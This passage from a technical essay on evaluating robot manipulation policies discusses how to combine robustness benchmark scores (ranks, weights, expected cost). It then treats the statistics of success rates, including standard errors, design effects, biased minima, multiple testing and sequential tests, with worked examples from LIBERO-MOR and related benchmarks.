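Another approach combines only the order of the policies on each factor and ignores the size of the differences. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual mean as utilitarian and proposes ranking systems by rules from social choice theory, the study of voting. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the Kemeny consensus for benchmarks of language systems. This is the ranking with the fewest pairs of systems in a different order from the separate task rankings, totalled across tasks. The paper reports that its methods are more reliable and robust than the mean.

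Ranks have a clear advantage when tasks use different units, such as seconds and percentages. Success rates already share a unit, and converting them to ranks discards the size of the differences, which a buyer needs to know. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 beats π0-FAST on four of seven factors, so a majority vote across factors puts π0 ahead. But one of those wins, on layout, is by 70.4 to 70.3 per cent, while π0-FAST wins on camera by 66.4 to 15.8 per cent. With all seven factors weighted equally, π0-FAST averages 63.0 per cent and π0 averages 55.9 per cent (own calculation).

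Rankings by place can also change when someone adds a policy that isn't in contention. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare benchmarks to elections in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks that combine rankings. Under this theorem, if there are at least three candidates, no rule that can combine any possible set of rankings meets all three of these conditions: it follows any unanimous preference, no single voter controls the result, and its order of any two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two.

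LIBERO-MOR provides an example with average places over the five domains (own calculation):

| Policies in the comparison | CogACT's average place | TBD-VLA's average place |
|---|---|---|
| All except GR00T-N1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| All seven | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Adding GR00T-N1.7 moves TBD-VLA from second to third, although no success rate has changed. GR00T-N1.7 is worse than CogACT in every domain, so it never lowers CogACT's rank. But it beats TBD-VLA on language and on the robot's sense of its own position, which moves TBD-VLA down one place in each. The Kemeny consensus keeps TBD-VLA second with or without GR00T-N1.7, because TBD-VLA beats CogACT in three of five domains and the majority votes contain no cycle. When there is a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, adding a policy can change the order of the others under Kemeny too.

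A mean of success rates with fixed weights doesn't depend on which other policies are in the table, but rescaling the scores can change the order, as happened above with ratios of failures and successes. Zhang and Hardt found that the rankings of existing benchmarks are highly unstable under changes that should be irrelevant. The description of *BenchBench* (2024), Social Foundations of Computation's software package for testing benchmarks this way, gives weak models and changes of metric as examples, and says that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its ranking is. This is a concern for robustness benchmarks, which deliberately cover very different faults.

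Combining ranks also requires a choice of weights. If each factor gets one vote, vision factors account for ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 votes. *What are the best systems?* mentions a weighted Kemeny consensus as future work, but that would also require choosing weights.

### Equal weights or weights for a particular workplace

Chen and colleagues defend uniform weights as a transparent and reproducible basis for comparison. Anyone can recompute the score, and nobody can adjust the weights afterwards to favour a policy. This is a strong argument for using them on a public leaderboard, but uniform weights are neutral only with respect to the chosen list of factors. A leaderboard could reduce that problem by also showing a score that first averages within groups of similar factors, as in the table for LIBERO-MOR. The weights also affect what developers work on, since ten extra points on image noise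 add 1.6 points to a LIBERO-Plus total, while ten on background texture add only 1.1.

For a single workplace, it is better to weight each condition by its expected frequency, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do in their definition of corruption robustness. A factory could get these frequencies from its maintenance records. The average should include ordinary working conditions, which the usual robustness scores leave out.

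If some failures are worse than others, the weights should also include their cost:

expected cost(p) = Σ_f q_f k_f [1 − S(p, f)]

where q_f is the share of episodes under condition f, including the clean condition, and k_f is the cost of one failure there. Consider an invented site where 75 per cent of episodes are clean, 20 per cent have delayed commands and 5 per cent have a camera out of focus. With the LIBERO-MOR success rates, averaged over severity levels, π0.5 would succeed in 85.8 per cent of episodes and TBD-VLA in 85.7, which is practically a tie. If a failure with an unfocused camera costs three times as much as any other, perhaps because the robot drops things it can't see properly, the expected cost per 100 episodes is 20.9 units for π0.5 and 17.8 for TBD-VLA (own calculation).

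The result is only as reliable as the estimates of frequency and cost. In this example, raising the share of unfocused episodes from 5 to 6 per cent, with correspondingly fewer clean ones, gives TBD-VLA the higher success rate as well. A buyer with rough estimates should therefore try a range of plausible weights. If the preferred policy changes within that range, measuring how often the camera loses focus may be more useful than running another benchmark.

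## How many episodes does each summary need?

The number of episodes a summary needs depends on how it combines the cells. A mean over all the cells of a large benchmark can be accurate to within a point, while a worst-factor score from the same episodes may be several points too low. ImageNet-C hardly has this problem because it tests every classifier on 50,000 images per cell, whereas robot benchmarks usually run tens or hundreds of episodes.

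If a policy's true success rate is S and its n episodes are independent, the observed rate has a standard error of

SE = √[S(1 − S) / n]

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed success rate. The table gives the standard error and the interval for a policy that succeeds half the time, where the standard error is largest. The last column gives the difference in success rate between two policies that a test of this size would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level (own calculation).

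| Episodes or images | Where this number occurs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | COLOSSEUM, one task under one factor | 10.0 | ±20 | 37 |
| 80 | RoboCasa-Shift, one condition | 5.6 | ±11 | 22 |
| 200 | LIBERO-MOR, one cell | 3.5 | ±7 | 14 |
| 600 | LIBERO-MOR, one factor | 2.0 | ±4 | 8 |
| 13,200 | LIBERO-MOR, all perturbed episodes | 0.4 | ±0.9 | 1.7 |
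| 50,000 | ImageNet-C, one cell | 0.2 | ±0.4 | 0.9 |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly puts the number of independent trials needed to tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one at about 356 per policy. Few groups run that many in a single condition. *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten episodes per task, treats the result for any one task as a coarse indication, and recommends at least 100 for differences under 10 points. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs 100 episodes per scene for robot policies but only five for AI agents that control the robot through tools. On real robots, 10 to 60 trials are typical, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), quotes a Toyota Research Institute team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical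 noise".

A large drop in success rate takes far fewer episodes to detect than a small one. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy on cleaning up a spill, first with a familiar towel and mug and then with a different towel and a taller mug. Success fell from 80 to 28 per cent, and their test needed eight trials in each condition to confirm the drop. For another policy, they raised the share of episodes with distracting objects from 20 to 40 per cent. Success fell from 68 to 59 per cent, but 100 trials in each condition weren't enough to confirm the drop. They estimate that confirming a difference of this size would require a budget of 500 trials.

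The formula fails when every episode succeeds or every episode fails, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval is a common alternative that still works in these cases. In their screening for RoboCasa-Shift, Wang, Liu and colleagues saw no successes in ten attempts at getting toasted bread, which gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent. The interval narrows to between 0 and 1.9 per cent for π0.5's 0 out of 200 under the strongest defocus blur in LIBERO-MOR (own calculation).

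### Why 200 episodes may count as fewer

Two episodes of the same task tend to end the same way, so the second adds less information than the first. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* gives an example in which two policies tried to fold a shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements. One succeeded in 72 per cent of runs and the other in 80 per cent. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the difference came entirely from the remaining ten runs per policy.

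A standard correction divides n by the design effect, which depends on the number of episodes per task, m, and the correlation ρ between outcomes on the same task:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Each LIBERO-MOR cell has five episodes of each of 40 tasks. If episodes of the same task had a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the cell's 200 episodes would carry as much information as 91 independent ones. A factor has 15 episodes per task, and its 600 episodes would be equivalent to only 115 independent ones if the correlation were the same across severity levels (own calculation). Running three times as many episodes on the same tasks would therefore add little information.

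This correction applies to claims about tasks in general. For a claim about these 40 tasks only, the simple formula slightly overstates the error, because every policy attempts each task the same number of times and a task that always succeeds adds no randomness. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of trials.

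Dependence between episodes is stronger when each one starts where the last one ended. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which simulates a factory without resets between jobs, recommends treating a whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence between its jobs. It also warns that the usual corrections for grouped data can be unreliable with few runs.

Repeated episodes also can't show how much retraining would change a policy. COLOSSEUM used one training seed per baseline, and LIBERO-MOR tested one released version of each policy. Their results are weaker evidence about the training methods than about those particular policies, since a second training run might give a different worst factor.

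### Means and retention

A mean over many cells is the most stable summary because chance errors in different cells largely cancel. π0.5 leads TBD-VLA by 3.2 points over the 13,200 perturbed episodes of LIBERO-MOR, or 5.3 standard errors if all episodes are independent. This is convincing for the benchmark's 40 tasks, but less so for other tasks. Each task supplies 330 episodes, so if π0.5's advantage varied enough between tasks to produce a correlation of just 0.02 among episodes of the same task, the lead would no longer be statistically significant for new tasks (own calculation).

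Retention is less stable because it also depends on the clean episodes, of which LIBERO-MOR has only 200 per policy. The delta method estimates the error of a ratio from the errors of its two parts. For retention R = S/C, with n_S perturbed and n_C clean episodes,

(SE of R / R)² ≈ (1 − S) / (n_S S) + (1 − C) / (n_C C)

For π0.5, the first term is 0.000045 and the second is 0.000155, so the 200 clean episodes account for more than three quarters of the variance. Its retention of 64.6 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 62.8 to 66.4. TBD-VLA's retention is 2.3 points lower, which is 1.7 standard errors. The evidence that π0.5 ranks first is therefore much weaker for retention than for the mean, although both use the same perturbed episodes.

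The most efficient remedy is to run more clean episodes. Running 2,000 instead of 200 would reduce the standard error of π0.5's retention from 0.9 to 0.5 points and increase the total number of episodes by about 13 per cent. If both policies' success rates stayed the same, π0.5's lead in retention would then be about three standard errors (own calculation).

For a single cell, most of the error in retention usually comes from the perturbed episodes, but when clean success is low, both the clean and perturbed success rates are unreliable. Morgan and colleagues set a 10 per cent limit on clean success for their averages in Colosseum V2. With 200 episodes in each condition, if success on a task at that limit falls to 5 per cent, retention is 50 per cent, with an interval from 24 to 104 per cent. A fall from 50 to 25 per cent gives the same retention with an interval from 38 to 66 per cent (own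 calculation).

A bootstrap can produce similar intervals without a formula. It randomly draws as many episodes as the original test had, with replacement, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated values form the interval. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how policies encode actions, uses 10,000 repetitions to estimate the standard error of each success rate. It gives no intervals for its benchmark averages, although the same procedure could produce them.

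### The observed minimum is too low

Suppose a policy succeeds in exactly half of its attempts under each of 14 factors, and a benchmark runs 25 episodes per factor. Some factors will do worse than 50 per cent by bad luck, and the minimum selects the unluckiest. The expected minimum of 14 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.70 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-factor score is

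50 − 1.70 × 10 = 33 per cent

If a policy's true success rate is 50 per cent under every factor, its lowest measured rate will still tend to be lower by chance, so the policy can look as if it has a weak factor when it has none. With 22 factors and 600 episodes each, as in LIBERO-MOR, the expected minimum would be about 46 per cent. For worst-cell success, with 66 cells of 200 episodes each, it would be about 42 per cent (own calculation).

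The bias in the minimum is largest when many factors are nearly tied and almost disappears when one is clearly the worst. OpenVLA-OFT's 0.3 per cent with distractor instructions is far below its other factors, so that factor did not come last by chance. π0.5's two blur factors are nearly tied, which probably makes its minimum too low by a little under one point (own calculation).

Choosing the best of several results causes the opposite bias. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy with 20 real trials per task and reported the best. It acknowledges that this biases the success rates upward and that its intervals don't account for the selection. If all three versions had a true success rate of 50 per cent and their trials were independent, the best observed rate would average about 59 per cent (own calculation).

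A count of factors below a threshold is also unreliable when scores are close to the threshold. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 scores below 50 per cent on five factors, but two of those scores are 48.7 (changed camera pose) and 49.2 (noise in the reported hand pose). The standard error is about two points, so a different sample of episodes could have given a count of three.

### Which LIBERO-MOR differences are larger than chance?

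GR00T-N1.7 has a worst-factor success of 36.5 per cent and π0.5 has 33.2, each from 600 episodes. Under simple independence the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.365 × 0.635 + 0.332 × 0.668) / 600] = 0.027

or 2.7 points. The gap of 3.3 points is about 1.2 standard errors, so these results don't settle the order. Taking account of the fixed 200 episodes at each severity level raises this to about 1.4, still too low. TBD-VLA, at 36.0 per cent, falls between the two. A reliable test of a 3.3-point gap would need about 3,200 episodes per factor for each policy, more than five times as many as the benchmark ran (own calculation).

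Worst-cell success gives a clear result with fewer episodes. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 33 of 200 episodes in its worst cell and π0.5 in none of 200, a gap of about six standard errors. If both policies had the same true success rate, the probability of a difference at least this large would be below one in ten billion under an exact test. Chance remains an implausible explanation even after allowing for the 4,356 ways to pair a cell of one policy with a cell of the other (own calculation). TBD-VLA's single success in 200 episodes is again statistically indistinguishable from π0.5's zero.

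These tests cover only chance variation between episodes. They don't address the unexplained loss at LIBERO-MOR's mildest settings, which running more episodes would not remove. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes such a problem on a real robot. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before a reorganization of the lab, but in 0 of 8 runs from the same starting arrangements afterward. Repeating a few reference episodes in each session is an easy way to notice such a change.

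### Matching episodes and resampling by task

Matching each perturbed episode with a clean one removes the part of the error that both share. With n pairs, of which b change from success to failure and c from failure to success, the absolute drop has a standard error of

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

For the mildest camera change in RoboCasa-Shift, b and c are both 4 out of 80 pairs. The standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 7.0 if the clean and perturbed episodes were unrelated. Without matching, the same precision would take almost four times as many episodes. Matching helps less when more outcomes change. At the middle camera setting, it reduces the standard error only from 7.4 to 6.1 points (own calculation).

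Policies that attempt the same scenes can be compared this way too. *SuperSuit* uses McNemar's test, which counts only the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails. LIBERO-MOR also matches its episodes by task and starting state, so anyone with the episode records could calculate smaller errors than those above.

Resampling should follow the same structure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommend a stratified bootstrap for reinforcement learning, which redraws runs separately within each task so that every resample contains all the tasks. They found that the intervals were too narrow with only three runs per task. For a claim about new tasks, a bootstrap should instead redraw whole tasks, keeping each task's results together. In LIBERO-MOR, this would mean drawing 40 tasks with replacement, each with its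 clean and perturbed episodes for all seven policies.

Agarwal and colleagues also favour the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, partly because it needs fewer runs than the median to reach a similarly small uncertainty. It would be a poor choice for averaging over perturbation factors, because discarding the lowest quarter of 22 factor scores would remove the five worst entirely, and the average could then hide a collapse on any of them.

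### Testing many cells at once

LIBERO-MOR's 66 cells and seven policies allow 1,386 comparisons between two policies in the same cell. If all the policies were equally good, about 69 of these would appear significant at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. For two policies with success rates near 50 per cent in one cell, it raises the gap required for significance from about 10 points to 21 (own calculation). Someone who names a few important comparisons before seeing the results can correct for only those, which keeps the required gap much smaller.

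Claims of dominance don't need a correction for multiple tests. To show that one policy is better on every factor, every test has to succeed, so each can use the full 5 per cent significance level. π0.5's smallest lead over UniVLA on any of the 22 factors is 7.3 points, under camera shake. This is 2.5 standard errors, so π0.5's dominance at factor level holds up, assuming simple independence (own calculation). Snyder and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction when they test whether one policy beats another on all of three tasks, which is stricter than necessary.

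### Scoring the worst factor on new episodes

The minimum is biased because the same episodes are used both to pick the worst factor and to score it. A benchmark can avoid this by using half of the episodes to find the worst factor and the other half to score it. In the example with 14 equal factors, the expected score is then exactly 50 per cent.

This method has a smaller bias in the other direction. Sometimes the first half picks a factor that isn't truly the worst, and then the score is too high on average. Expected scores from the two methods therefore lie on either side of the true worst-factor success:

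expected observed minimum ≤ true minimum ≤ expected score on the second half

If the two scores are close, the bias is probably small. Splitting the episodes makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, because only half of them contribute to the score. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the precision, but the two runs may yield different factors. Such a disagreement is worth reporting, since it means that the benchmark can't reliably identify the policy's main weakness.

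### Ranges of places instead of a single ranking

Giving each policy a range of places shows how uncertain a ranking is. If k of the n policies are significantly better than a given policy and m are significantly worse, its place is between k + 1 and n − m. Correcting the tests for all pairs of policies gives at least 95 per cent confidence that every range contains the policy's true place. The table gives these ranges for LIBERO-MOR, using a Bonferroni correction for 21 pairs and assuming independent episodes (own calculation).

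| Policy | Possible places by mean success | Possible places by retention |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 | 1–4 |
| TBD-VLA | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| CogACT | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 3–4 | 1–4 |
| AVA-VLA | 5–6 | 5–7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5–6 | 5–7 |
| UniVLA | 7 | 5–7 |

The mean separates most of the policies, but retention only divides them into a better group of four and a worse group of three. π0.5's lead over GR00T-N1.7 in retention is just short of significant, so analyzing the matched episodes might narrow its range. The data are insufficient to rank π0.5, TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 by worst-factor success.

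Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) group policies in a similar way in *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison*, which is not the Xu and colleagues paper with the same main title. They compared four policies on real robots and gave two policies different letters only if a corrected test found a difference between them. Their method separated all four, while an older one could not separate the middle two after 641 trials of each.

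### Stopping early on real robots

Real trials are slow, so researchers may be tempted to run 20, look at the results, and add more if the difference isn't yet significant. Each extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. Sequential tests allow repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence. In the method of Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, the evidence X starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

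X_new = X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing the pair. For a 5 per cent error rate, the test stops when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5 for illustration, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row would be enough (own calculation).

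The scores can include partial credit for completed steps, which often shortens the test. On five simulated tasks, comparing two policies took 598 trials with partial credit, 1,280 with success alone, and 2,000 with a test of fixed length. But partial credit measures how much of a task a policy completes. In a real apple-cutting task, it distinguished the policies after 29 trials of each, while success rates had not done so after 50, so a buyer who needs a finished job would still not know which policy finishes more often.

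Early stopping is better suited to choosing between two policies than to filling in a table of success rates. A test that stops when one policy pulls ahead tends to exaggerate the difference between them, and the table's cells end up with different numbers of episodes. Sequential tests also require independent trials or an analysis that accounts for dependence. For a simulated benchmark, it is simpler to fix the number of episodes in advance and publish each episode's outcome with its task, starting state and seed.
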